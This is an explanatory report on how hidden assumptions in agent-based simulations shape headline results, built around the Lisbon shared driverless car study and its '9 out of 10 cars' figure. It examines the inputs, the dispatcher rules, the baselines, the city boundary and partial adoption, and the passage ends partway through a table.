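# Hidden assumptions in agent-based simulations of automation, from shared driverless cars to AI workers

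## What a simulation with agents does and what its results depend on

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many individual actors, called agents, follow rules and interact. Researchers use the results to calculate totals, such as the number of cars a city uses. Since about 2013, transport researchers have used such models to estimate how many cars a city would still need if fleets of shared driverless vehicles replaced private ones. The best-known estimate comes from *Urban Mobility System Upgrade* (2015), a study of Lisbon by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank for transport policy. It concluded that such a fleet could make as many as nine in ten of today's cars unnecessary, but only "under certain circumstances". The Forum's media release left out that condition in its headline, *Self-driving shared vehicles could take 9 out of 10 cars off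 city streets* (2015). CleanTechnica's headline, *Simulation Suggests Self-Driving Vehicles Will Make 90% Of Urban Cars Redundant* (2016), also changed "could" to "will".

Any number from a simulation can be quoted without its conditions in this way, and researchers now publish such numbers about AI and jobs too. How much the omission matters depends on how the simulation produced the number.

### Agents, rules and a run

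*Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025), a survey, describes the method as a way to study social phenomena by representing the behaviour of individuals. A typical model has a population of agents, each with its own information, such as an income or a location. The agents follow rules, which may be as loose as seeking greater utility or as exact as cutting prices by 5% when stock exceeds a target. They act in an environment, such as a road network or a set of prices. The modeller also needs a scheme for updating the agents and a way of recording what they do. In a run, the agents act and react step by step until the program stops. The output is whatever the modeller chose to record, and any totals in it result from the agents' actions instead of being set beforehand.

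Totals that arise in this way can be hard to predict, even from very simple rules. *Agent-Based Modeling* (Bonabeau, 2002) describes a game for 10 to 40 people. Each person secretly picks two others, A and B, and moves to keep A between himself and B. Everyone mills about, apparently at random. Then the organiser changes one instruction, so that each person must stand between A and B, and almost at once everyone bunches tightly together.

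In a transport example small enough to run by hand, a village and a town lie 5 km apart, ten minutes by car, and four people travel between them on a weekday morning.

| Traveller | Trip | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | village to town | 8:00 |
| Bruno | village to town | 8:05 |
| Carla | town to village | 8:15 |
| Duarte | village to town | 8:30 |

Today each of them drives a private car. Together the four cars drive 20 vehicle-kilometres, the total distance covered by all vehicles, with or without passengers. The simulation then replaces the private cars with a fleet of shared cars, which serve passengers one after another. The shared cars start in the village, and a traveller who calls one will wait at most five minutes. If no car can arrive in time, the program adds another. After the last trip, every car returns to the village.

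At 8:00 the first car takes Ana and reaches the town at 8:10. Bruno calls at 8:05, and since the first car could not get back to him before 8:20, the program adds a second. Carla takes the first car, which is in the town when she calls. It reaches the village at 8:25, in time for Duarte. At the end both cars are in the town and drive home empty. Two cars have done the work of four, but they have covered 30 vehicle-kilometres instead of 20. The extra 10 km are empty driving, the distance a vehicle covers without a passenger.

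### If A, then B

The toy run shows that two cars are enough for the village if these four people travel at these times, wait no more than five minutes and all use the fleet. This is a conditional result, and it gives no information about how likely the conditions are to hold. Formally, if agents start in states S and engage in behaviours B, then after N interactions they will be in definite new states, S′ = B(S, N). Axtell and Farmer, who give this formulation, call each run a "sufficiency theorem" because the starting states and rules suffice to produce the outcome. Other starting states and rules might produce it too, and the theorem does not establish which of them, if any, exist in the real world.

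Most models include some chance, for example in the order in which agents act, so modellers usually make many runs with different random numbers and report the spread. The spread measures how much chance affects the results within the model, but not how uncertain the model's conditions are. If every run assumes that everybody in the village is willing to use the fleet, even a thousand runs do not show what would happen if some people were unwilling.

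The same difference separates a scenario, which describes what would follow from chosen conditions, from a forecast, which describes what somebody expects to happen. Climate researchers publish both and have had to define the terms. As the IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, uses the term, scenarios do not assign likelihoods. The IPCC's *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking* describes them as plausible and internally consistent futures that are "neither predictions, projections nor forecasts". According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast or prediction when it is branded "most likely". Under these definitions, the same curve can be a scenario in one document and a forecast in another without any change to the model.

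The Lisbon figure comes from a study that the International Transport Forum, the think tank behind it, later described in *Transport and Covid-19* as an examination of a "what if" scenario. Roughly, if shared driverless cars take over every car and bus trip in the city, strangers ride together in them, and the underground keeps running, then about a tenth of today's cars can deliver nearly the same trips. In a headline, "could" may mean either that this is feasible once the conditions hold or that there is a fair chance of it happening.

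These readings can lie far apart. Suppose a result needs four conditions, and each has a 70% chance of coming true, independently of the others. The chance that all four come true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A reader who would have accepted any one of the conditions as probable should therefore think their conjunction improbable. (The result might still come about by some other route, so 24% is not a forecast of the result either.)

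### Where an assumption can sit

Assumptions can enter a simulation through the input data, the rules of behaviour, what the modeller leaves out, and the baseline, which is the present-day quantity the modeller compares with the simulated one. The toy village is small enough to show how each of these can affect the results.

Input data describe who travels, from where and when, before anything changes. The four trips above might come from a survey of one ordinary Tuesday. If Duarte leaves at 8:05 instead of 8:30 on another day, three people in the village want a car within five minutes of each other, and the fleet needs three cars even though the rules are the same. A modeller who averages over many days, or picks a quiet one, will get a smaller fleet than one who plans for the busiest morning of the year.

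Rules of behaviour determine what the agents are willing to do. If Ana and Bruno accept a shared ride, in which strangers travel in the same vehicle at the same time, one car can leave the village with both of them at 8:05 and serve Carla and Duarte afterwards, so a single car is enough. Without shared rides, one car is still enough if everybody will wait fifteen minutes, but two are needed at any limit from five to fourteen minutes. Rerunning a model with changed assumptions to find such jumps is called a sensitivity analysis.

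The rule that affects the results most is often the adoption share, the fraction of trips, people or firms that the modeller places in the new system. So far it has been 100%. If only Ana and Bruno join and the others keep their own cars, the fleet needs two cars and two private cars remain, so the village has four cars, as many as before. If Ana and Carla join instead, one shared car serves both and the total is three. Adoption is 50% in both cases, so half adoption need not bring half the benefit, and the size of the benefit depends on who joins.

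What the modeller leaves out is harder to see because no line in the program shows it. The toy village, for example, has no prices. If the shared car is cheap, a fifth resident, Eva, who now cycles to the town at 8:05, may start calling one. The fleet would then need three cars, and the distance would rise to 40 vehicle-kilometres, twice today's figure. Eva's new car trip is an example of induced demand, extra use that appears because something has become cheaper or easier. Omissions can also make a result look worse than it should. The village has no bus. If it had one and Bruno took it, one shared car would be enough for the other three.

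The baseline is applied after the simulation has finished, and different baselines can give different headline figures for the same fleet, all of them correct. Two shared cars replace the four private cars used that morning, a cut of 50%. But the village may have six registered cars, two of which stayed in their garages, and compared with all six the cut is 67%. The baseline could also be the number of private cars on the road at the busiest moment. That number is two, as at 8:07, when only Ana and Bruno are driving, so by this measure the fleet saves nothing.

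### Assumptions in print and out of sight

In this report, a hidden assumption is a condition that a result depends on but that readers can't see where they encounter the result. The researchers may have stated it in full elsewhere. The Lisbon study, for example, has two premises, that the fleet should deliver the same trips as today and that it should replace all car and bus trips. Both appear in the first paragraph of its executive summary, but they are hidden from most people, who see only the headline.

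Some assumptions are in the program itself, where even a careful reader of the report may miss them. In the village's shared ride, Ana called at 8:00 and Bruno at 8:05, yet the car waited for both. That works only if the dispatcher knew at 8:00 that Bruno was about to call. Otherwise, Ana's car leaves on time, Bruno needs another, and the fleet is two cars again. The description of the ride a few paragraphs ago did not mention this condition, yet the result looked just as solid.

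None of this is a reason to prefer guessing. *Why Model?* (Epstein 2008), a lecture by one of the founders of agent-based social science, points out that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a migration would unfold is already running a model. In such an implicit model, "the assumptions are hidden" and nobody has tested whether they are consistent. Epstein therefore sees the choice as one between implicit and explicit models, and favors explicit ones because others can see their assumptions, change them and watch what happens. They can also try a wide range of values to find where a result is robust and where it changes abruptly. This seems right, but only people who have the model in front of them get this advantage. When a newspaper reports only the number, its readers have to imagine the conditions behind it, so they attach a precise figure to an implicit model of their own.

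### What a model is for

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on its purpose. Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, including to explain, to guide data collection, to put plausible bounds on outcomes and to discipline a policy debate. Four purposes matter most for simulations of automation, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

An illustration makes an idea clear by showing a case. The classic one is Thomas Schelling's model of housing, from around 1970, in which sharply segregated neighbourhoods can form even if each household wants only about 30% of its neighbours to be of its own kind. One such example is enough to show that strong prejudice is not necessary for segregation, but it is not evidence about what caused segregation in Chicago, where strong prejudice may well have played a part.

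To explore how a set of rules behaves in general, the modeller needs more than one example and has to run the program over a wide range of values, try to break the pattern and check the code for errors. If the simulation is meant to explain something in the real world, the rules should also be plausible for the people in question, and the output should match what observers recorded. Even if the match is good, different rules might fit equally well.

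Prediction is the most demanding purpose for a model, because the model must repeatedly forecast, with useful accuracy, data that the modeller did not have. Fitting data already in hand is weak evidence that a model can predict, since the modeller can adjust it until it fits. Success at one purpose also doesn't show that a model will succeed at another. In 1972 a team working for the Club of Rome published a computer model of the world to illustrate how delayed feedback could end in a collapse of population. The team warned that its graphs were not exact predictions, but much of the public debate treated them as predictions anyway.

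Researchers disagree about how separate explanation and prediction are. Epstein considers them distinct, since plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not let anyone predict the time and place of the next one. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009), a reply in the same journal, argues that prediction should play more than a minor part in judging an explanation. It says Epstein's position "contradicts centuries of scientific practice" and comes from a needless fear that agent-based models need defending because they don't forecast. Both positions have some merit. An explanation that rules out nothing is hard to distinguish from a story. Plate tectonics does not give the date of an earthquake, but it does predict where earthquakes will cluster, and geologists would have dropped the theory if they had clustered elsewhere.

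The Lisbon researchers used real trips and a real street map as inputs, but this does not make their simulation a forecast, because the data do not test its results. No city has yet moved all its car and bus trips to a shared driverless fleet, so the 9 in 10 figure cannot be checked against a real case. Researchers can still test the conditions it depends on, one at a time: whether strangers will share a car, whether cheaper travel leads to more of it, and whether the cars in the baseline are the ones the fleet would replace.

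## How the Lisbon model turned a day's trips into a fleet of cars

The Lisbon simulation grew out of a model of ordinary taxis. In a conference paper, Martinez, Correia and Viegas (2013) simulated a working day on which passengers could share a taxi with strangers for a lower fare. Some passengers hailed a taxi in the street, others walked to a rank or phoned a dispatcher, and anyone who waited too long left the system.

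Two of the three, Luis Martinez and José Viegas, later worked on the 2015 study for the International Transport Forum. Martinez was its principal author and did the modelling, partly while still at the University of Lisbon, and Viegas initiated and supervised the work. The new agents made almost no decisions. A fixed rule determined how each person travelled, and everyone assigned to the driverless fleet waited for a car and rode in it.

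The Forum's Corporate Partnership Board, a group of companies that take part in its work, initiated and funded the study, with Michelin and Nissan as the participating members. *Shared Mobility* (Viegas and Martinez, 2016) lists Ford, Google, Uber and Volvo among the participants in the follow-up a year later. The Forum's member countries did not scrutinise the 2015 report. A tyre maker and a car maker had no obvious reason to want a study to find that nine in ten cars could be removed, and none of the model's rules obviously favours them.

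### From a travel survey to 840,000 requests

The simulated trips are based on a travel survey that the city of Lisbon published in 2005. The survey covered only a sample of residents, so the team used a model from its earlier research to generate a complete set of trips with the same pattern. This produced a synthetic weekday with about 1.2 million trips inside the city limits and no disruptions such as heavy rain or a metro strike. Each trip has a start time, a purpose, the traveller's age, and an origin and destination on a grid of squares 200 metres wide.

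A fixed rule then assigns each trip a mode of transport. Anyone going less than a kilometre walks or cycles. Anyone going further takes the metro if both ends of the trip are close to a station and the journey needs at most one change. Everybody else calls a car from the fleet. The rule puts 8% of trips on foot or bicycle, 22% on the metro and 70% in the fleet, or roughly 840,000 car requests. In versions of the model without a metro, the fleet's share rises to 92%, or about 1.1 million requests.

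The simulated travelers don't consider fares, the weather or heavy bags, and the rule assigns some of them to the wrong kind of transport. The report's tables give two figures for today's share of walking and cycling, 11% and 18%, so the rule moves some people who now walk into cars. If the true share is 18%, this adds 120,000 requests, a seventh of the fleet's load, although most would be for short rides. These extra requests make the model overestimate the fleet size needed. The researchers acknowledge that the rule also sends some bus passengers to the metro who may prefer the bus, which reduces demand for the fleet.

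The model also treats every traveller as a separate request, so a couple going to dinner count as two people who want the same journey at the same time. In a fleet of shared rides they will probably end up in one car anyway, but in a fleet that carries one passenger at a time they need two, so the model overestimates how many cars that fleet needs.

### The dispatcher and its limits

A central dispatcher assigns each request to a car as the request comes in. It has no information about future requests, so the result doesn't depend on the foresight that let one car wait for both Ana and Bruno in the toy village. For each request, it searches for the car and route that take the least time, counting both the new passenger and anyone already on board. The fleet has cars for two, five and eight passengers.

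The dispatcher must start each trip no more than five minutes late and put no more than eight people in a vehicle. A ride may take at most 20% longer than the direct journey, up to ten extra minutes, and cover at most 20% more distance, up to two extra kilometres. A journey that takes ten minutes today can therefore take up to seventeen, with five minutes of waiting and two of detour. The ten-minute ceiling applies only to rides that would take over fifty minutes, and few trips inside a city of 85 square kilometres can be that long, so the 20% limit usually determines the maximum ride time.

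The team simulated two kinds of fleet. "TaxiBots" carry strangers together, while "AutoVots" carry one passenger at a time. A TaxiBot with no next passenger drives to one of 60 stations around the city, and an idle AutoVot parks itself. All cars take the fastest route, and their speeds depend on the road and the hour.

The researchers ran each version of the model once, for a single day. They write that results may vary somewhat between runs but that the main indicators are very stable. They give no figure for the variation.

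### What full replacement produced

Four of the runs replaced every car and bus trip in the city. The table gives the fleet size, its share of the 203,000 cars the team took as today's total, and the change in vehicle-kilometres over the day.

| Fleet | Metro | Cars needed | Share of today's cars | Vehicle-kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rides | yes | 21,120 | 10.4% | +6% |
| Shared rides | no | 25,917 | 12.8% | +22% |
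| One passenger at a time | yes | 34,082 | 16.8% | +44% |
| One passenger at a time | no | 46,249 | 22.8% | +89% |

The "9 out of 10" headline comes from the first row, the most favourable of the four. The last row, with no shared rides and no metro, still removes nearly eight cars in ten, so the broad finding that a small fleet can do the work of a large one holds. But the 46,249 cars in that row together drive almost twice as far as today's cars, because they replace the buses and cover long distances empty. In the morning peak, the distance driven rises by 9% in the first row and by 103% in the last, and the researchers call the first increase manageable but not the second. All four rows also depend on everyone joining. When the team left half of the trips in private cars, most or all of the saving disappeared.

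The table also shows roughly how much ride sharing and the metro each reduce the number of cars needed. Sharing rides cuts the fleet by about 13,000 cars with the metro running and by about 20,000 without it. The metro cuts a single-passenger fleet by about 12,000 cars but a shared-ride fleet by only about 5,000. Without the metro, those 5,000 extra cars would absorb some 264,000 metro trips a day, or 55 per car, well above the fleet average. Metro passengers are probably easy to pool because many start from the same few places. The team found that concentrated boarding points did more to fill the cars than concentrated destinations.

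### Why a tenth of the cars can be enough

A private car in Lisbon is in use for about 50 minutes a day, and its average trip takes 18 minutes, so it makes fewer than three trips a day. The shared fleet handles 840,000 requests a day with 21,120 cars, or about 40 per car, which is roughly 15 times as many. But the shared fleet also has to carry former bus passengers. In the report's baseline, private cars make 48% of all trips, while the shared fleet has to make 70%. The number of cars therefore falls by a factor of about 10 rather than 15, which is the headline result.

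The same point holds more generally. At any moment,

cars in use = (requests per hour × hours of car time per request) ÷ riders per car

This is a version of Little's law from queueing theory. Suppose 600 people an hour ask for a car, and each trip, including the drive to the pick-up, takes 15 minutes. Then 150 cars are busy at any moment. If passengers always ride in pairs and the detours add no time, 75 are enough. The result does not depend on how many cars people own. Private cars spend most of their time parked, so a fleet that keeps moving can replace many of them even if nobody shares a ride.

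The fleet has to be large enough for the busiest moment of the day. In the run with shared rides and a metro, 21,105 of the 21,120 cars were on the road in the morning peak, so that peak sets the size of the fleet, and most of the cars could stay parked for much of the night. (The report's figures for how long a shared car works don't agree with each other. The summary gives 12 hours a day, while a table of idle time implies more than 14 in every scenario.)

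The formula is easy to try on the model's own figures for single-passenger cars. Between 7 and 10 a.m., the single-passenger fleet with a metro drives 29% of its daily distance. If it also receives 29% of its daily requests then, that is about 82,000 an hour. The average wait is 3 minutes and the average ride 11.4, so each request occupies a car for about 14.4 minutes. The formula gives roughly 20,000 cars, but the simulation had 34,000 on the road. The simulated fleet is larger because demand in the busiest few minutes is higher than the three-hour average, rush-hour rides are probably slower than the daily average, and some cars are driving back from places where nobody needs them. The five-minute limit also requires a car close to every possible caller. The formula therefore gives a minimum fleet size, and the simulation shows how many more cars are needed.

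Comparing the two kinds of fleet also shows roughly how full the shared cars must be. With a metro, shared rides reduce the fleet by a factor of 1.6, from 34,082 to 21,120, but lengthen each passenger's wait and ride by a factor of nearly 1.4, from 14.4 minutes to 19.7. To serve the same trips, the shared cars must therefore carry about 1.6 × 1.4, or 2.2, people at a time. This agrees well with the average of 2.3 in slides on the follow-up study by Martinez and Viegas, in *Concepts and impacts of new urban shared mobility alternatives*, although that study had looser waiting limits. So the headline result depends on cars carrying, on average, more than two people who each asked for a ride separately, and on those people accepting trips that take longer than driving. The team calculated that drivers who switched to shared rides would spend 8% more time from door to door, even assuming that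 they now spend three minutes per trip looking for parking.

### What a longer wait does

The toy village's fleet halved abruptly at a limit of fifteen minutes, but such jumps smooth out with hundreds of thousands of travellers. When the International Transport Forum team raised the maximum wait from five minutes to ten, the fleet shrank by 11%, which would remove about 2,300 of the 21,120 cars. The distance driven fell by at most 3%.

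The average number of people travelling together rose by 27%. Fuller cars alone should have cut the fleet by 21%, since 1 ÷ 1.27 is 0.79. The actual cut was about half that because the dispatcher used some of the extra time to collect people from further away, which raised the car time per request by about 13%, according to the formula.

The report's clearest sensitivity analysis tests the waiting limit. Doubling it from five minutes to ten reduces the fleet from about 10% of today's cars to about 9%, so the headline result depends little on which limit is used. Switching between shared and single rides changes the fleet size far more. In another test, a fleet of electric cars with a range of 175 km and a recharging time of 30 minutes needed only 2% more vehicles.

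### What the team left out

The researchers list most of the omissions near the end of the chapter on results. They did not estimate what the fleet would cost to run, what passengers would pay, or what today's trips cost. The model is therefore, in their word, "agnostic" about whether people would be better off overall. They also leave out fairness between groups and the effect on jobs, which they expect to be significant. The model has no prices and therefore no induced demand, which the team leaves for later work.

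The other large omission is how cars slow one another down. Each car moves at a speed the model looks up for the road and hour, and cars never queue behind one another or block a street while someone gets in. In the 2013 taxi model, Martinez and colleagues explicitly assumed that the number of taxis had no effect on speeds. That is reasonable when taxis are a small part of the traffic, but harder to defend when the fleet makes up nearly all of it.

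Under the formula, if cars travel 10% slower, each trip takes about 10% longer and the fleet has to grow in proportion. The team's own figures suggest that this matters little for the headline scenario, shared rides with a metro, but a good deal for the others. At 8 a.m., trunk roads in the base case carry 42.5% of their technical capacity. The headline scenario raises this only to 44.5%, but single-passenger cars without a metro raise it to 68.9% and more than double traffic on local streets. The count of 46,249 cars for that last scenario is probably too low, because the cars would slow each other down.

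### The earlier studies

The team compared its work with several earlier studies of shared fleets. Four are useful here because each treats a different part of the fleet-size formula especially carefully or especially loosely.

Lawrence Burns and two colleagues at Columbia University published the first of these studies in 2013. It simulated driverless fleets for Ann Arbor in Michigan, for Manhattan and for a planned new town in Florida. According to the International Transport Forum review, a shared fleet in Ann Arbor could serve the 120,000 residents who drive less than 70 miles a day with 15% of the vehicles they now need. In Manhattan, 9,000 driverless taxis could replace 13,000 ordinary ones, with average waits under a minute.

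In this model all cars drive at the same speed. Requests arrive at a constant average rate, so there is no rush hour. Trips begin and end at random points in the region, so there is no morning flow of commuters into the centre that leaves the cars on the wrong side of town. The constant rate and the random points both make the fleet smaller, unless the modeller picks the rush-hour rate as the constant. *Reinventing the Automobile* (Burns, 2012), a set of slides from the year before, gives some of the inputs for Ann Arbor. The city's 200,000 private cars each make 3.7 trips a day and are in use for 60 minutes, or 4% of the time. If trips were spread evenly over 24 hours and no car ever drove empty, 4% of the cars would be enough. A real fleet needs more cars to cover peaks and empty driving and to keep waits short.

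Spieser, Treleaven and colleagues, in *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Design and Evaluation of Automated Mobility-on-Demand*, worked out that price for Singapore, mostly with algebra instead of simulated agents. Their smallest possible fleet, m, has to satisfy

m > Σ λ(d + e) ÷ Σ v

where the sums run over the hours of the day. In each hour, λ is the number of trips people request, d is the average length of a trip and v is the average speed of a car. The top line is the distance that the requests create in a day, and the bottom line is the distance one car can cover. The remaining term, e, is the shortest average distance that a car must drive empty to reach its next passenger. It is zero only if trips begin and end in the same places. If many people travel from the suburbs to the centre in the morning, somebody has to bring the cars back, and e measures the least driving that this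 takes. The authors criticise earlier work for leaving this term out.

With data from a 2008 household survey and taxis, the formula gives a minimum of 92,693 cars to replace every form of personal transport in Singapore, including buses and trains. The formula only requires the fleet to keep up with demand over the whole day, so passengers could wait for hours at rush hour, which Spieser and colleagues call unacceptable. In their simulations of larger fleets, average waits peaked at about half an hour with 250,000 cars and at under fifteen minutes with 300,000. Singapore had 779,890 passenger vehicles in 2011, so a fleet of 300,000 is 38% of the existing one. The ratio is much higher than Lisbon's 10% because no one shares a ride and the fleet also replaces public transport. The closest Lisbon scenario, a single-passenger fleet without a metro, has a ratio of 23%. According to the Volpe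 Center, a US government transport research centre, co-author Emilio Frazzoli later presented the 300,000-car fleet in a talk as a thought experiment.

In *The Travel and Environmental Implications of Shared Autonomous Vehicles*, Fagnant and Kockelman (2014) simulated an artificial city, ten miles square, where only a few people switch to shared cars. They took trip patterns from Austin, Texas, and from national survey data, and assigned about 3.5% of trips to shared cars that carried one party at a time. To find the fleet size, they ran the simulation 20 times, adding a car whenever somebody had waited ten minutes, and averaged the resulting fleet sizes to get 1,688 cars. This fleet then served about 60,500 trips a day for 100 simulated days. Each car made 36 trips a day, the average wait was 18 seconds, and the distance driven rose by 10.7%.

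Fagnant and Kockelman's best-known result, that each shared car replaces nearly twelve private ones, comes from a calculation they did after the simulation. They used the US average of about three car trips per licensed driver per day to estimate that 60,500 trips correspond to about 20,000 drivers, and assumed 0.99 cars per driver. They add that the figure would be eight or nine if people in the city used their cars as intensively as people in Seattle do.

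The hundred days also give some support to the Lisbon team's decision to run each scenario once. The number of trips per day varied by only about 0.6%, so a single run of a much larger city should be stable too. But all hundred days use the same probabilities, so none of them represents an unusual day.

For New York, *Quantifying the benefits of vehicle pooling with shareability networks* (Santi, Resta and colleagues, 2013) concentrated on riders per car. It used the records of 150 million taxi trips in Manhattan to build a network in which each trip is a point, and a line joins two trips if one taxi could serve both without delaying either passenger by more than a set time. An algorithm then picks the best set of pairs. With a permitted delay of five minutes, pairing cuts total travel time by 40%. The abstract gives this figure without its main condition, that the program has every trip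 of the day in advance. When it has only the requests made within a minute of each other, the saving is 32%. Including the time taxis spend driving empty, which sharing doesn't change, lowers the savings to 30% and 24%.

Sharing also gets easier as the number of riders grows. *Scaling Law of Urban Ride Sharing*, a later study with taxi data from four cities, estimates that in London or Berlin 17% of trips could be pooled if there were one request every two hours per square kilometre, and 60% if there were five times as many. Lisbon's simulated fleet receives over 400 requests an hour per square kilometre, so matches are easy to find, provided that everyone is willing to share.

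The New York records also show that 13,586 taxis made about 400,000 trips on a typical day in Manhattan in 2011, or 29 each, with an average of 2.9 drivers sharing each cab. Each car in Lisbon's single-passenger fleet would need to make about 25 trips a day with a metro and 24 without. Each shared car would handle 40 requests a day, or about 18 full journeys at 2.2 riders per car. Both fleets would make fewer journeys per car than New York's taxis did.

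## What the fleet was compared with: city boundary, baseline and partial adoption

The nine-in-ten figure comes from comparing 21,120 simulated cars with 203,000 present-day ones. The simulation produced only the first number. The team chose the second separately, and also decided which trips the fleet had to serve and how many people would join it. Changing any of these choices changes the figure, even with the same dispatcher and waiting limits.

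### Trips across the city limits

The International Transport Forum team simulated 1.2 million trips, all inside the municipality of Lisbon, which has about 565,000 inhabitants. The metropolitan area has 2.8 million people, who make over five million trips a day. The model therefore leaves out three-quarters of the region's trips, including every commute from the suburbs into the city. The researchers state this boundary in their chapter on Lisbon, and Martinez and Viegas labelled the model "currently only urban core" on a slide about the follow-up study.

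The city-only model left out many of the region's longer trips. In 2017 Viegas and Martinez extended it to the metropolitan area for the International Transport Forum, in *Transition to Shared Mobility*. By their figures, trips inside the city were 22% of the region's trips but only 9% of its passenger-kilometres (one person travelling one kilometre). Trips between the city and its suburbs were 23% of trips but 46% of passenger-kilometres, so on average they were about five times as long as trips inside the city. Cars carried 76% of travel between the city and its suburbs, compared with 57% of travel inside the city.

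Long trips make it harder for a shared car to replace private ones. A commuter owns one car whether the drive takes ten minutes or forty, but a longer drive occupies a shared car for longer. Suppose everybody travels into the centre between 7:00 and 9:00 and nobody travels out, so that a shared car drives back empty after each passenger. If the drive takes ten minutes, the car can set off every twenty minutes and bring in six people, replacing six private cars. If it takes forty minutes, the car can bring in only two people and replace two private cars.

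Including the suburbs would favor the fleet in some ways. Commuters heading for the same place at the same hour are easy to pool. Suburban households also own more cars, and any fleet looks smaller when compared with a larger stock of private cars. The 2017 figures imply about 370 registered cars per 1,000 people in the region, compared with 217 in the city.

The 2017 results do not show how large the effect is, because the researchers changed the transport system as well as the boundary. They replaced the driverless cars of 2015 with six-seat "Shared Taxis", which collect people at the door, and "Taxi-Buses", minibuses with eight or sixteen seats that people book half an hour ahead. In the regional version, minibuses also took people to railway stations. With everyone using this system, the distance driven over the day fell by 48% in the region and 40% in the city, so the reduction was larger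 with the wider boundary. Viegas and Martinez give several reasons, including that cars carry more of the travel outside the city, so there is more to replace, and that the feeder minibuses move some of it onto trains. The share of trips using rail, metro or ferry rose from 12% to 17%. The team did not simulate the 2015 fleet, which had no feeder services, on the region's trips.

Leaving out the suburbs also means that "city streets" in the headline excludes cars driven in from outside Lisbon. About 370,000 cars entered the city every day in 2018, according to a city council strategy document cited by the Lisbon news site A Mensagem (2023). Slides on the website of Portugal's environment agency, the Agência Portuguesa do Ambiente (2022), give a similar figure, also credited to the council. The 2015 fleet replaces none of these journeys. If the 370,000 come on top of the 203,000 cars in the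 baseline, 573,000 cars use the city's streets in a day. Replacing the 203,000 with 21,120 shared cars would leave about 391,000, a cut of 32%.

The 2017 study includes a case in which shared services replace buses, taxis and some car trips inside Lisbon, while the suburbs stay as they are. Traffic in the city fell by 18% with a ban on non-residents' cars for one weekday a week, and by 30% with a ban for three weekdays. It fell by 51% when the whole region switched completely.

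### Where the 203,000 cars came from

The 2015 report's table of fleet sizes calls the 203,000 the "current Lisbon car fleet" and gives no source. Elsewhere in the report, the same number is the total count of Lisbon's parking spaces, with 153,000 on the street and 50,000 off it. The researchers also write that at most 160,000 cars are parked at the same time, filling 78% of capacity, which implies a capacity of about 203,000 spaces.

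The equal numbers of cars and parking spaces could be a coincidence, but other figures in the report imply fewer cars. At 217 cars per 1,000 inhabitants, 565,000 people own about 123,000 cars. Today's cars drive 3.8 million km a day in the model, which makes about 127,000 cars at the 30 km a day per private car given in the report's summary. The team also compares the fleet with the 60,000 cars on the road at the busiest time.

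| What counts as "today's cars" | Number | The 21,120 shared cars as a share | Private cars per shared car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in the report, equal to the parking spaces | 203,000 | 10% | 9.6 |
| Most cars parked at one time | 160,000 | 13% | 7.6 |
| Daily distance ÷ distance per car | 127,000 | 17% | 6.0 |
| Cars owned by residents | 123,000 | 17% | 5.8 |
| Cars on the road at the peak | 60,000 | 35% | 2.8 |

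If the baseline had been the residents' cars, the headline would have been "8 out of 10", which is only slightly less striking. The baseline matters more in the least favourable scenario, single-passenger cars without a metro. That scenario's 46,249 cars are 23% of 203,000 but 38% of the residents' 123,000, so the cut shrinks from nearly eight cars in ten to about six.

These calculations use rounded figures, and 203,000 may still be a fair count of some group of cars. Private cars account for 48% of the 1.2 million daily trips, or 576,000. Fifty minutes of daily use implies about 2.7 trips per car, so these trips would take 211,000 cars, or 176,000 if each carried 1.2 people, the average in the 2016 follow-up. The 203,000 falls between these two results, but this doesn't support it if the team got the 50 minutes by dividing total driving time among 203,000 cars. The estimate from distance,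 127,000, may also be too low. Driving 30 km in 50 minutes means averaging 36 km/h, which is fast for a city, so the 30 km may include driving outside Lisbon.

The most natural explanation for a baseline well above 123,000 is that it includes cars from outside the city, along with company cars registered elsewhere. But then the baseline doesn't match the model's boundary, which covers only trips inside Lisbon. A commuter from Sintra, a suburban municipality, might drive to work in Lisbon and use the car for an errand at lunchtime. The fleet would replace the car for the errand but not for the drive from Sintra, so the commuter would still need it. The baseline should count only the cars that people could give up if the fleet served their trips inside Lisbon, and that number is probably closer to 123,000 than to 203,000. If the other 80,000 are commuters' cars, they are already counted among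 the 370,000 that enter every day, and the cut in cars using the city's streets falls from 32% to 21%.

The peak baseline has a similar problem that is easier to demonstrate. The researchers say that over 60,000 cars are on the road at once at peak times today, and that the 21,105 shared cars on the road in the morning are 65% fewer. But in their table of distances, today's cars drive only 1.04 million km between 7 and 10 a.m. The shared cars average about 18 km/h in that period. At that speed, 60,000 cars would drive 1.08 million km in a single hour, and about 19,000 cars on average would be enough to drive 1.04 million km in three hours.

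Some of the gap must come from comparing the busiest moment with a three-hour average, and today's peak traffic may be slower than the fleet's, but a factor of three is a lot for these differences to explain. The 60,000 probably include cars arriving from the suburbs or passing through, whose trips the model leaves out. If so, the true reduction in moving cars is much smaller than 65% and may be close to zero. That would fit the 9% rise in distance driven in the morning peak, and the same thing happened in the toy village.

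Later publications did not clarify the baseline. The International Transport Forum's 2016 study reports that the city would need only 3% of its current private cars, and Martinez and Viegas's slides give percentages "relative to current = year 2010" but no number of cars. At its busiest the simulated system used 5,886 Shared Taxis, or 2.8% of today's cars according to the study's main table, so the baseline was again a little over 200,000 cars. The 3% also leaves out the minibuses, which the researchers compare with today's buses. With the 3,042 small and 1,018 large minibuses, the fleet comes to 9,946 vehicles, nearly 5% of the baseline.

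In 2017 the baseline became the cars registered in the region. The regional system needed 42,245 Shared Taxis, or 4.1% of about a million cars, and another 34,335 minibuses. The city study's 5,886 Shared Taxis were 2.8% of its baseline but 4.8% of the cars that residents own. Compared with residents' cars, the city therefore needed a higher percentage than the region, so the rise from 2.8% to 4.1% can't simply be attributed to adding long trips.

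### When only half the trips move

In the half-adoption runs, the team split the trips that people do not make on foot, by bicycle or by metro equally between the fleet and conventional private cars. These runs lost most or all of the saving.

| Fleet | Metro | Shared cars | Private cars | Total as share of 203,000 | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rides | yes | 10,900 | 147,767 | 78% | +30% |
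| One passenger at a time | yes | 18,358 | 148,050 | 82% | +51% |
| Shared rides | no | 13,265 | 194,537 | 102% | +60% |
| One passenger at a time | no | 22,887 | 194,275 | 107% | +91% |

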